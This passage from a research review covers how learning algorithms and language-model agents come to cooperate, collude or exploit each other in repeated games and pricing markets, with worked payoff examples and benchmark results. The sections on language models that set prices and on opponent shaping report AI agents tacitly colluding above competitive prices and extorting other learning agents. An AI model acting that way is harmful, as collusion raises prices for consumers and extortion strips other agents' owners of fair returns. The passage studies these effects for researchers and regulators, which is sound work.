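With the standard payoffs, this can happen to two learners without memory, each with one estimate for cooperating and one for defecting, when α = 0.15 and δ = 0.9. After a long spell of mutual defection, the estimate for defecting is about 10. Suppose both then happen to switch to cooperation, and the estimate for cooperating rises to 30. Defecting would actually be worth 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32, since the other player wouldn't react. But a learner updates its estimate for defecting only when it defects, and each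 update closes only 15% of the gap between the estimate and 32, so it takes 15 defections to lift the estimate from 10 to above 30. If exploration fades before then, both players go on cooperating although neither would punish a defection.

A learner that also updated its estimate for the action it didn't take would discover the gain from defecting without having to defect. *The impact of artificial intelligence design on pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2024) reports the corresponding effect in a pricing game. Prices stayed above the competitive level when sellers updated only their estimate for the price they had charged, but quickly fell to that level when sellers also updated their estimates for the prices they hadn't charged.

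Simulations can therefore produce high prices with or without punishment, and increasing exploration is one way to distinguish the two cases. In Kasberger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas, most of the cooperation at R = 32 disappeared when learners explored more, which suggests that it came from unfinished learning. At R = 48 and a high δ, more exploration strengthened cooperation and moved learners towards win-stay lose-shift, a strategy that punishes defection. Meylahn and Schäfer's results are consistent with this, since their learners could keep cooperating without any decline in exploration. However, a real pricing game offers many more choices than the two moves in a prisoner's dilemma, so learners may take much longer to find a strategy that punishes defection.

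The distinction matters to regulators. If high prices come from unfinished learning, a seller with a better program could profit by undercutting, and prices might fall as programs improve. If high prices depend on punishment, better programs could make collusion more stable. Meylahn and Schäfer note that this kind of collusion is most likely legal under current competition law. They suggest measuring the harm by how often programs charge high prices, rather than by whether they eventually settle on them.

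Training time is a practical obstacle for simple Q-learners. Kasberger and colleagues trained their pairs for hundreds of thousands of rounds or more. A shop that changed its price every hour would need more than eleven years to complete 100,000 rounds, and its costs and customers would change in the meantime. A seller could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would then meet rivals it hadn't trained with.

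### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need this training, because they already contain some information about markets and price wars. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pricing agents based on language models compete. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high prices went. The researchers also found that the agents' stated concern about starting a price war contributed to the high prices.

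This resembles the threat of punishment more than the accidental cooperation of learners without memory, because a seller that expects a price war has a reason not to undercut. It also makes the outcome harder to predict from the market alone. For a Q-learner, the payoffs, δ and a few learning settings determine how likely cooperation is. For a language model, the wording of the prompt and the choice of model also matter, so results from 2024 may not carry over to the models sellers use now.

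### Sellers that react at different speeds

Prices can also rise without punishment or mistakes if one seller reacts faster than another, as in Brown and MacKay's study of allergy medicines.

Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If both choose at the same time, the equilibrium price is 4. Now suppose one seller can change its price only once a week, while the other reacts immediately with the price that earns it the most that week. The fast seller's best price is 3 plus a quarter of the slow seller's price. If the slow seller raises its price by 1, the fast one raises its own by 0.25, so the slow seller earns the most by charging more than 4.

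| | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at the same time | 4.00 | 4.00 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| One reacts immediately | 4.29 | 4.07 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Both maximise their joint profit | 6.00 | 6.00 | 36.0 | 36.0 |

Both sellers charge and earn more than they would at equal speed, and the slower one charges the higher price, as in Brown and MacKay's data. The slow seller has no reason to catch up, because its profit would fall back to 32. The increase in this example is small compared with full collusion, but it doesn't depend on patience, because the fast seller is maximizing its profit for that week.

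In the prisoner's dilemma, slow reactions make cooperation harder, because only the prospect of future rounds can keep a player from defecting. In pricing, by contrast, a seller's best price depends on its rival's, and fast replies help keep prices high even if the sellers care only about this week's profit. A ban on retaliation between pricing programs would therefore not remove this effect.

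## Learners that ignore the other's reactions and learners that allow for them

Some Q-learners cooperate only because their estimates of the gain from defecting are out of date. Regret minimisers, another widely used family of learning algorithms, correct such estimates quickly, and in the prisoner's dilemma they always stop cooperating. Their measure of success leaves out how the other player reacts, so they stop even against tit-for-tat, where steady cooperation would earn them three times as much.

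### Regret with the other's moves held fixed

Regret is how much more a player would have earned by always playing the best single action, if the other player's moves had stayed the same. Against any opponent, a good algorithm keeps its regret over n rounds below a constant times √n, so regret per round shrinks towards zero. If both players of a zero-sum game (where one's gain is the other's loss) have low regret, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. World-champion poker programs rely on this result.

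In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is always the best fixed action. With the standard payoffs, each cooperative move adds 2 to a player's regret if the other player cooperates and 1 if it defects. Defecting adds nothing, so a player's regret is at least the number of times it has cooperated. If an algorithm keeps its regret below 2√n over n rounds, it can cooperate in at most 2% of 10,000 rounds and 0.2% of a million rounds.

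Multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm of this kind, stops cooperating much sooner than that. It keeps a running total of what each action would have earned, and the odds of choosing the worse action shrink exponentially as the gap between the totals grows. Defection's total grows by at least 1 more than cooperation's in every round, whatever the opponent does. With a learning rate of 0.1 and starting from even odds, the odds of cooperating are at most 1 to 148 after 50 rounds.

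### Counting the other player's reactions

In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) proposed a different measure, policy regret. It compares what a player earned with what the player would have earned by using one action throughout, with the other player reacting to that action. The table applies both measures to 100 rounds against tit-for-tat.

| Player's moves | Total payoff | Regret | Policy regret |
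|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |

The cooperator's regret is 200 because defecting 100 times against the same cooperative moves would have earned 500. But tit-for-tat would not have kept cooperating with a defector. Policy regret accounts for this, which reverses the ranking.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that a player cannot always keep both ordinary regret and policy regret low. In their example, a player gets ½ for repeating an action it has just used twice and 1 for switching to another. If its last two actions differed, it gets 0 whatever it does. The best plan is never to switch, but in each round switching would have given the player 1 instead of ½, so its ordinary regret grows by ½ a round. Any player that keeps its ordinary regret low in this game gets almost nothing.

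Policy regret is also harder to minimise, and no algorithm can guarantee that it stays low against an opponent with unlimited memory. Suppose one possible opponent plays grim trigger, and another cooperates forever if the player's first move was a defection and defects forever otherwise. A learner that doesn't know which one it faces can make the wrong first move, after which the opponent will defect for the rest of the game whatever the learner does.

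If the opponent remembers only the last few rounds, a learner can keep each action for a block of rounds longer than that memory and compare the blocks' payoffs. Against tit-for-tat, ten rounds of cooperation after a block of defection earn 0 + 9 × 3 = 27, while ten rounds of defection after a block of cooperation earn 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. Comparing blocks therefore shows that cooperation is better, which the learner couldn't find out from single rounds. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies the same reasoning to opponents that react to a learner's recent policies, since the opponent's response stabilizes once the learner has kept a policy for long enough.

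However, low policy regret doesn't guarantee cooperation. The 2018 paper shows that when two common regret minimisers play each other, both usually have low policy regret too. Such algorithms change their behaviour slowly, so a few different moves by one player would hardly have affected the other. Two learners that have both settled on defection therefore have low policy regret as well as low ordinary regret.

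*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) goes further and compares a player's earnings with what it would have earned with other whole strategies, which may react to the history and change over time. When two tit-for-tat players meet, the best alternative for either is to defect in the last round only. With the standard payoffs, this gains 2 in total however long the game is, so tit-for-tat has almost no regret of this kind. A player who always defects against another permanent defector has no such regret either. As in the folk theorem, cooperation is therefore one possible outcome but not the only one.

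Liu and colleagues prove that a learner can keep this kind of regret low only if the strategies in the comparison change slowly and neither they nor the opponent has perfect memory. Their algorithms assume that the influence of past rounds fades exponentially, which is not true of grim trigger. The experiments cover only the stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by matching the other's choice and one of the two matches gives both a higher payoff. Learners reached the better match more often than usual, but players in a stag hunt have no incentive to exploit a cooperator.

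### Late payoffs

Late rewards slow regret minimisers down. In the model used by *Gradient-free Online Learning in Games with Delayed Rewards* (2020), each action's reward has its own delay, so several rewards can arrive in one round and none in the next. In *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays*, Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) give the best regret an algorithm can guarantee against any opponent, which grows like the square root of n plus the sum of all the delays.

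If every payoff arrives eight rounds late, the delays add up to about 8n, so the bound triples from √n to √(9n). Leaving constant factors aside, the bound then allows cooperation in 3% of 10,000 rounds instead of 1%, and in 0.3% of a million rounds instead of 0.1%, so the share still shrinks towards zero. With payoffs 50 rounds late, multiplicative weights would cooperate half the time for the first 50 rounds, because it would have no information, and then stop as quickly as it would without the delay.

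Delay does more harm when two learners are adapting to each other. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both choose at random with equal odds. The strategies of plain regret minimisers circle the equilibrium and drift away from it, because each learner responds to what the other was doing a moment ago. "Optimistic" algorithms correct for this by counting the latest reward an extra time, as a forecast of the next one.

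Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025) prove in *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* that even a one-round delay cancels the benefit. If rewards arrive d rounds late and the learner counts the latest one w extra times, the size of the circles changes at a rate proportional to d − w + ½.

| Delay d | Extra weight w | d − w + ½ | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +½ | Grows |
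| 0 | 1 | −½ | Shrinks |
| 1 | 1 | +½ | Grows |
| 1 | 2 | −½ | Shrinks |

The formula comes from a simplified game in which strategies don't have to be valid probabilities, but simulations of the ordinary game showed the same pattern. With a delay of ten rounds, regret stayed small at weights of 11, 13 and 15 and was much larger at weights of 9 or less.

Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that a weight of d + 1 keeps the players' combined regret below a fixed limit, however long they play. In zero-sum games made up of two-player contests, the strategies converge to an equilibrium. Learning is slower, though, because the proof divides the learning rate by (d + 1)(d + 2)/2, which is 66 for a ten-round delay. The limit on regret grows by the same factor.

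Esposito and colleagues improve on this for two-player zero-sum games. Their algorithm doesn't need to know the delays in advance, and when both players use it, regret grows only in proportion to the largest number of payoffs outstanding at once. They also examine a method that runs several copies of a learner in turn, much like the threads players can use when they see each other's moves late. This method works well when both players use it, but its guarantee against an arbitrary opponent falls slightly short of the best possible.

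None of this helps cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where responding better to delay makes learners better at learning to defect. Fujimoto and colleagues' limit on combined regret applies there too, and each cooperative move adds at least 1 to regret. Two learners that use the correction will therefore make only a limited number of cooperative moves in total, even in an endless game.

### Crediting a late reward

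All these algorithms can match each late payoff to its round. Often, though, a learner receives only the reward and has to work out which action caused it, which is called the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, 2023) notes that feedback in most real decision problems is noisy and late and contains little information about its causes, so a learner can easily mistake luck for a good decision.

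In the simplest case of delayed rewards, a timestamp on each reward lets the learner match it to the action that produced it. Without timestamps, a learner can credit each action with all the rewards that follow within some window, but this includes many that the action didn't affect. If a window contains ten rewards that vary independently and the action affected only one of them, the learner needs about ten times as many trials to detect the same effect. Repeating the same action for many rounds also helps. If payoffs arrive two rounds late and the learner changes its action every 50 rounds, 48 of the 50 payoffs it receives between changes come from the current action.

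Reciprocity makes the problem harder because a move also affects payoffs in later rounds. A single defection against tit-for-tat gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round, or five rounds later if the observation lag is four rounds. A learner that credits the defection only with the payoff from that round will conclude that defection is better, even if every reward is timestamped correctly.

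The consequences of a move can take much longer to appear if the other player is also a learner. Suppose the other player plays thousands of games and then updates its policy once. A move in the first game may affect how it plays after the update, but no ordinary learning rule would connect that move to the later play.

### Opponent shaping

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a learner that takes this effect into account. Research on opponent shaping began with LOLA.

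In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two players' policies, and V₁ and V₂ for the discounted payoffs these policies produce. A naive learner makes a small change in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest, as if the other's policy were fixed:

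θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁V₁

Here ∇₁ is the rate of change with respect to player 1's policy, and α is the size of the step. LOLA instead assumes that player 2 is about to take a naive step of size β, and tries to maximise its own payoff after that step. This adds a term to the update:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁V₁ + αβ(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The factor ∇₂V₁ is how much player 1 gains when player 2's policy changes. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how player 1's policy affects the direction in which player 2 learns. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) emphasises that LOLA treats the opponent's next step as dependent on the LOLA learner's policy. A learner that only predicted the step and prepared for it would not have this term.

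A smaller example shows what the term does. Suppose player 2 has only one setting, its probability of cooperating in any round. Player 1 has two settings, its probability of cooperating after player 2 cooperated and its probability of cooperating after player 2 defected. All three settings start at 0.5, and each player's objective is its average standard payoff over a long game. With β = 0.2, player 1's settings change as follows, in multiples of α.

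| Player 1's probability of cooperating | Naive part | Extra term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After cooperation | −0.75 | +2.1 | +1.35 |
| After defection | −0.75 | −2.8 | −3.55 |

A naive player 1 would cooperate less, whether player 2 had cooperated or defected. With the extra term, player 1 cooperates more after player 2 cooperates and much less after player 2 defects, and so moves towards tit-for-tat. Player 2 has been learning to defect because player 1 initially treats it the same whatever it does. Once player 1 is about 43 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, player 2 starts to gain from cooperating more.

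Foerster and colleagues used payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 for T, R, P and S, with a discount factor of 0.96. That is above both the patience threshold of 0.5 and the δ* of about 0.67 for these payoffs, so cooperation was an equilibrium and not especially risky. In 50 training runs, naive learners still averaged −1.98, close to the −2 of permanent defection. LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and their play matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time. When the learners had to estimate the gradients from samples of play, LOLA's average dropped to −1.17.

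Naive gradient learners don't always end up defecting. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) studies a population of selfish learners that adjust their strategies to do well against the population as a whole. Differences in how fast individuals learn can determine whether they all end up defecting or reach stable cooperation close to the best possible outcome.

The next table gives the average payoff of the learner in each row against the learner in each column. Second-order LOLA assumes that its opponent uses LOLA.

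| | Against naive | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 |

LOLA is the best of the three choices against both opponents, so looking further ahead brings no advantage here. But the comparison includes only these gradient methods, and Foerster and colleagues leave open whether an opponent that searched more widely could exploit LOLA.

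### What LOLA has to know

The basic form of LOLA needs access to the opponent's policy, which a rival company is unlikely to allow. The agent can instead estimate the policy from the opponent's moves, but this is less reliable. In the Coins game, where taking the other player's coins counts as defection, LOLA agents with full access took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. Agents that relied on estimates did so about 60% of the time, not far above the rate for an agent that takes coins regardless of colour.

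LOLA also assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent acts as if it can shape the other without adapting in return. LOLA can even move away from a stable point where naive learners would have no reason to change. COLA is designed to make the two agents' assumptions about each other consistent. According to *LOQA* (2024), another successor, called stable opponent shaping, mixes LOLA with a more cautious lookahead method that has strong convergence guarantees.

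Some newer methods avoid modelling the opponent's learning step. The agent in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) uses fragments of the opponent's past moves to predict how the opponent would respond to each action the agent might take, then adds these predictions to its own action values. This requires much less information than a gradient of the opponent's policy, but predicting the next response doesn't by itself show how the opponent will learn over time.

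### Learning across whole games

An agent can also discover by trial and error how its behaviour affects a learning opponent. Researchers make this possible by treating a long series of games, with the opponent's updates in between, as a single game. If a move in the first game makes the opponent more cooperative in the tenth, the reward from the tenth counts towards that move. The agent doesn't need to know the opponent's learning rule, but it has to solve a credit assignment problem with very long delays.

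*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) divides earlier work into two approaches. The first models the opponent's update explicitly, as LOLA and advantage alignment (2024) do. The second learns across many updates, as learning-aware policy gradients (2025) do. This second approach requires a strict division between naive learners, which update often, and "meta-learners", which update slowly.

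The 2025 work also proposed an explanation of why shaping leads selfish agents to cooperate. An agent does best against a naive learner by extorting it, which means rewarding the learner just enough to make it cooperate and then taking most of the benefit. When two such agents meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation until both cooperate. Agents need to train against both kinds of opponent, because they learn shaping from naive learners and cooperation from each other.

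Weis and colleagues removed the division of roles. Their agents were small neural networks that played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Half of their games were against another learning agent, and half were against a simple program with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The agents had to work out from the moves which kind of opponent they faced. Because an agent read the whole history of the game, it could adapt during play without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Training changed the weights between games.

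The researchers used two training methods. One was a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly from rewards. The other trained a network to predict moves and rewards, then used it to simulate 15 rounds ahead before each move. Both methods led to cooperation between learning agents. When the researchers removed the simple programs from training, or told the agents who their opponent was, the agents learned to defect.

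To explain the result, Weis and colleagues reproduced it in stages with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection:

1. They trained an agent only against the simple programs. It learned to identify its opponent's strategy during a game and respond with the best reply.
2. They froze that agent's weights and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it. With the standard algorithm, the extorter earned about 1.25 a round, more than mutual cooperation would have paid. With the simulating method, it earned about 0.9, but still took the larger share.
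3. They let two extorters train against each other. Both became more cooperative, first within games and then, as their weights changed, from the start of each game.

The last stage was less reliable with the standard algorithm. Some pairs moved towards cooperation but later fell back into defection. Weis and colleagues argue that the approach should suit large language models, which already learn in context and train on varied material. This is still a conjecture, because the experiments used small networks that had played only one game.

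### Shaping as extortion

William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player in the prisoner's dilemma can force an unequal split on any opponent that adapts. With the standard payoffs, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after the other player exploited it, 7/26 after it exploited the other player, and 0 after mutual defection. In the long run, the gain of the player using it over the mutual defection payoff of 1 is always three times the other player's gain.

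Against the extorter, an opponent that always defects gets 1, while one that always cooperates gets about 1.91 and the extorter gets about 3.73. A learner that looks only at its own payoff will therefore move towards full cooperation, although it receives only about half as much as the extorter. If both players stuck to this strategy, each would need to gain three times as much above 1 as the other, which is possible only if both get exactly 1. Moving from mutual extortion to cooperation therefore depends on both agents adapting.

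When only one side shapes, the other can earn less than mutual defection would have paid. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma of *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), one language-model agent learned to shape another that was also learning. The shaper cooperated often at first, then just enough to keep its opponent cooperating, and finally even less. The opponent ended up averaging 0.1 a round. In another game, the shaper averaged 2.98 and its opponent 1.01. The results held when the researchers reworded the prompt or reversed the order of the actions in it.

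That opponent could have protected itself by always defecting, which guarantees at least the mutual defection payoff, but its learning rule was too short-sighted for it to find this defence. A shaper that reciprocates gives a naive learner a reason to cooperate, but it can use the same technique to train the learner to accept exploitation, and it earns more that way. An agent's owner therefore has to consider what others could teach the agent under its learning rule.

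### Choosing the learning algorithm

In 2003, Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed treating the choice of learning algorithm as a move in the game. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 working draft by Clifton and Riché, develops this idea for reinforcement learners. Each agent's owner submits a learning algorithm, the algorithms play each other, and each owner's payoff is their agent's long-run average reward. A pair of algorithms is a learning equilibrium if neither owner could gain by changing only their own algorithm.

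If two owners can choose only between tit-for-tat and a regret minimiser, two tit-for-tat agents each average 3 a round. Every other pairing averages 1 in the long run, because a regret minimiser stops cooperating and tit-for-tat then stops too. An owner who chooses tit-for-tat therefore loses nothing in the long run, and gains 2 a round if the other owner does the same. Two regret minimisers are also an equilibrium, but a weak one, because neither owner would lose by switching. In Foerster and colleagues' comparison of naive learning and LOLA, the only equilibrium is for both owners to choose LOLA.

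Clifton and Riché point out that LOLA has no general guarantee of this kind. Two learners may settle on policies that are an equilibrium of the game, even though one owner could have gained by submitting another algorithm that led the opponent to learn a different policy.

In Clifton and Riché's own construction, the owners first agree on how to measure joint welfare, for example by adding up both payoffs. Each agent then learns the policy that maximises this measure. Play is divided into blocks, and an agent keeps cooperating if the other followed the agreed algorithm throughout the last block. Otherwise, it learns a policy that hurts the other agent and uses it for one block. Each block has to be long enough for an agent to learn the policy it needs and then use it for most of the block. Clifton and Riché prove that this is a learning equilibrium under suitable assumptions about learning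 speed.

The proof requires that each agent can check whether the other is following the agreed algorithm. For cases where agents can't check this, Clifton and Riché built an agent that uses a statistical test. It fits two models to the other's recent moves, one of a learner that is trying to cooperate and one without that restriction, and punishes the other agent if the unrestricted model fits significantly better. In a prisoner's dilemma with noisy rewards, two of these agents reached full cooperation. Against a naive learner, the agent detected that its opponent wasn't cooperating, and both ended up defecting. In these experiments the agent knew its opponent's learning rate, which real competitors might not disclose.

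### Learning to cooperate with people

People can't submit an algorithm for inspection, and they won't wait thousands of rounds for an agent to learn. S#, an algorithm published in 2018, can establish cooperation within a few rounds. Its designers began by comparing 25 existing algorithms across many two-player games lasting 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. Regret minimisers performed poorly. Algorithms similar to tit-for-tat did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not consistently in other games. Only S++ was among the best on all six measures of performance at every length.

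S++ chooses between a set of simple strategies, including several equilibrium strategies and a basic learning algorithm. It cooperated well with copies of itself, but when researchers paired it with people in four games, the pairs reached the mutually cooperative solution in less than 30% of rounds. People paired with each other also failed to cooperate consistently.

S# adds messages to S++. At the start of each round, it can describe its current strategy by sending short statements from a fixed list, such as a proposal to cooperate. It also uses the other player's messages to choose its next strategy. Sending a message doesn't lower a player's payoff or commit it to anything. Messages were easy to add because S++ already works with strategies that people can understand, whereas the numbers inside a neural network would be hard to turn into a proposal.

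The designers tested S# in three studies with 220 people and 472 repeated games. In the final study, participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or a machine. Messages doubled mutual cooperation between two people and between a person and S#. Many participants couldn't tell S# from a person. Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did, and copies that couldn't send messages cooperated about as often as pairs of people who could.

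S# had two advantages over people. It rarely stopped cooperating once both players had established cooperation, and it usually did what it had announced, because its messages came from its plan. Many people broke their promises or defected after several rounds of cooperation, which almost always lowered their own payoffs. The designers estimate that if people had avoided these mistakes, they would have done nearly as well with each other as two copies of S#.

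## Language models in repeated dilemmas

Language models can play a game without being trained on it, but their behaviour depends on their general training and on how the researcher describes the game. Experiments can therefore test whether the factors that matter in theory, such as the chance of another round or the record of past moves, also affect the models' choices.

### Repetition and four alternatives

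Tewolde and colleagues built a benchmark called CoopEval, which compares repetition with other ways of making cooperation an equilibrium. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts instructed each model to maximise its own points in four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma**, with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0.
- **Public goods game.** Three players each keep one point or contribute it. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and splits the result equally among all three.
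- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both get that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2.
- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest more money with a second player, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

In the repeated version, the models knew that each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, and they saw the last three rounds. The researchers ran every game for 15 rounds but gave later rounds less weight, so that no game ended early by chance. They ran every combination of models three times, for more than 50,000 decisions.

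In two other versions, partners changed every round. A model saw either a basic record of its partner's last three rounds or an extended record that also covered the partner's earlier partners. In the last two versions, the models designed and voted on either a mediator that could play for them or a contract that moved points between players depending on their actions. The table gives average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if all players defect and 1 is the payoff if all cooperate.

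| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Changing partners, basic record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Changing partners, extended record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
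| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Repetition helped in every game, but the results did not follow the patience thresholds. For grim trigger, the threshold is 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, 0.25 in the traveler's dilemma and 0.625 in the trust game. All four are below 0.8, so cooperation was always an equilibrium. Yet the models did badly in the traveler's dilemma, which requires the least patience, and best in the trust game, which requires the most. In the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round. The public goods game also has a third player, so retaliation against one free-rider hurts the other contributor.

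Mediators and contracts make cooperating much less risky. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating yields 2 points and playing independently yields at most 1. If the other player doesn't delegate, the mediator defects, which is the best reply to either move. A contract could require anyone who defects on a cooperator to pay the cooperator 2 points. The defector then ends up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

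Unlike repetition, contracts and mediators need someone to enforce the agreement. They also have to be simple enough for the players to use. Contracts scored higher than mediators because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. A high average score across players can hide exploitation. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's result varied widely between runs, and Tewolde and colleagues say the model is sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

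### When better-earning models spread

These averages weight every model equally, but people who use agents might switch to whichever model earns the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by giving each model an equal share of the population, then growing or shrinking that share depending on how much the model earned against the current mix. After 1,000 steps, the average score under repetition had risen from 0.59 to 0.99. Under mediators and under contracts, it came within 0.001 of full cooperation. In the one-round games, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

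A population with only two types shows why repetition reverses the direction. Suppose some agents use grim trigger and the rest always defect in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, with δ = 0.8. The table gives the average discounted payoff per round for the type in each row.

| | Against grim trigger | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 2 | 0.8 |
| **Always defect** | 1.4 | 1 |

Grim trigger earns more than defection if it makes up over a quarter of the population. Once it does, its share keeps growing, which makes it even more profitable. Below a quarter, defectors take over. In a one-round game, defectors earn more at any share.

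The 0.99 therefore depends on the starting mix, and most of CoopEval's models reciprocated. The simulation keeps each model's behaviour fixed and never introduces new models. A model built to exploit forgiving partners might spread where none of these six could. Over 1,000 steps, small differences in payoff can also drive a model to extinction. At the learning rate Tewolde and colleagues used, if one model consistently earned 0.1 points more than another, its share relative to the other's would grow about 22,000-fold, yet the payoffs for each pairing come from only three runs.

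The simulated change comes from replacing models, not improving them. In the repeated traveler's dilemma, the final population earned the full cooperative payoff of 5. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B would have earned less than 3 against that population, so owners who kept them would not have shared the gain.

### Do models respond to the length of the future?

In theory, cooperation depends on how likely another round is. Tewolde and colleagues tested this in the prisoner's dilemma with continuation probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The last row of the table shows the share of players who must use grim trigger for cooperation to be worthwhile if everyone else always defects.

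| | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, score | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Changing partners, basic record, score | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Changing partners, extended record, score | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Share of reciprocators needed | 43% | 25% | 11% |

With repetition, the scores show no trend across the three continuation probabilities. This is consistent with theory, because all three are above both the patience threshold, which is 0.5 for these payoffs, and δ*, which is about 0.67. With changing partners and a basic record, cooperation fell as continuation became more likely, the opposite of what theory predicts. Tewolde and colleagues call this counterintuitive and don't have a firm explanation. The scores with the extended record don't fall steadily, so some of the pattern may be chance.

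Zhu and colleagues tested a wider range of discount factors in their game with changing partners. In each round, a donor can pay 1 to give a recipient 5, and the recipient then posts a public message about the donor. Roles alternate, so a donor that refuses saves 1 now but risks losing 5 in the next round. Cooperation can be an equilibrium if the discount factor δ is at least 1/5. The table shows the percentage of donors that helped at three discount factors, one below this threshold and two above it.

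| Model | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 1 | 97 | 98 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4 | 36 | 69 |
| Kimi-K2 | 52 | 65 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 27 | 90 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24 | 1 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50 | 62 | 60 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 100 | 100 | 99 |

o4-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved much as the theory predicts. They almost never helped below the threshold and usually helped above it. o4-mini hardly changed between 0.5 and 0.99, so an experiment confined to that range would have found it insensitive to δ, as CoopEval did for its models. GPT-4o Mini helped at every discount factor, including 0.1, where helping can't pay.

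The range probably explains only part of the disagreement between the two studies. Zheng and colleagues' experiment with random endings also used continuation probabilities on both sides of the thresholds, but the models' average cooperation barely changed.

The prompts also differed. CoopEval told its models there was an 80% chance of another round. Zhu and colleagues gave their agents a numerical discount factor and told them to maximise the discounted total. Their prompts also described the one-shot deviation principle and asked the agents whether deviating now would raise their total payoff. These instructions gave the agents most of the calculation. At δ = 0.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that defecting gained 1 immediately and that the expected loss of reputation was worth less.

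Zhu and colleagues found that removing the description of equilibrium reasoning made little difference for most models. They report that test for a discount factor (δ) of 0.99, where a model that cooperates regardless of δ would also do well. A better test would give the same models the same plain instructions at several values of δ on both sides of the threshold. The evidence so far suggests that some reasoning models can take δ into account when the prompt draws attention to it, but it doesn't show that they do so without that cue.

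### Reputation and gossip

When partners change every round, an agent can't retaliate against the one that exploited it. Other agents have to do so, and they need a record of how that agent has behaved. CoopEval's basic record is weak in theory because it doesn't show how the victim of a defection had behaved before, so an agent that defects to punish a defector looks just as bad as one that exploits a cooperator. The extended record solves this problem, yet the models cooperated less when they had it. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information, or the way they presented it, hurt cooperation more than it helped.

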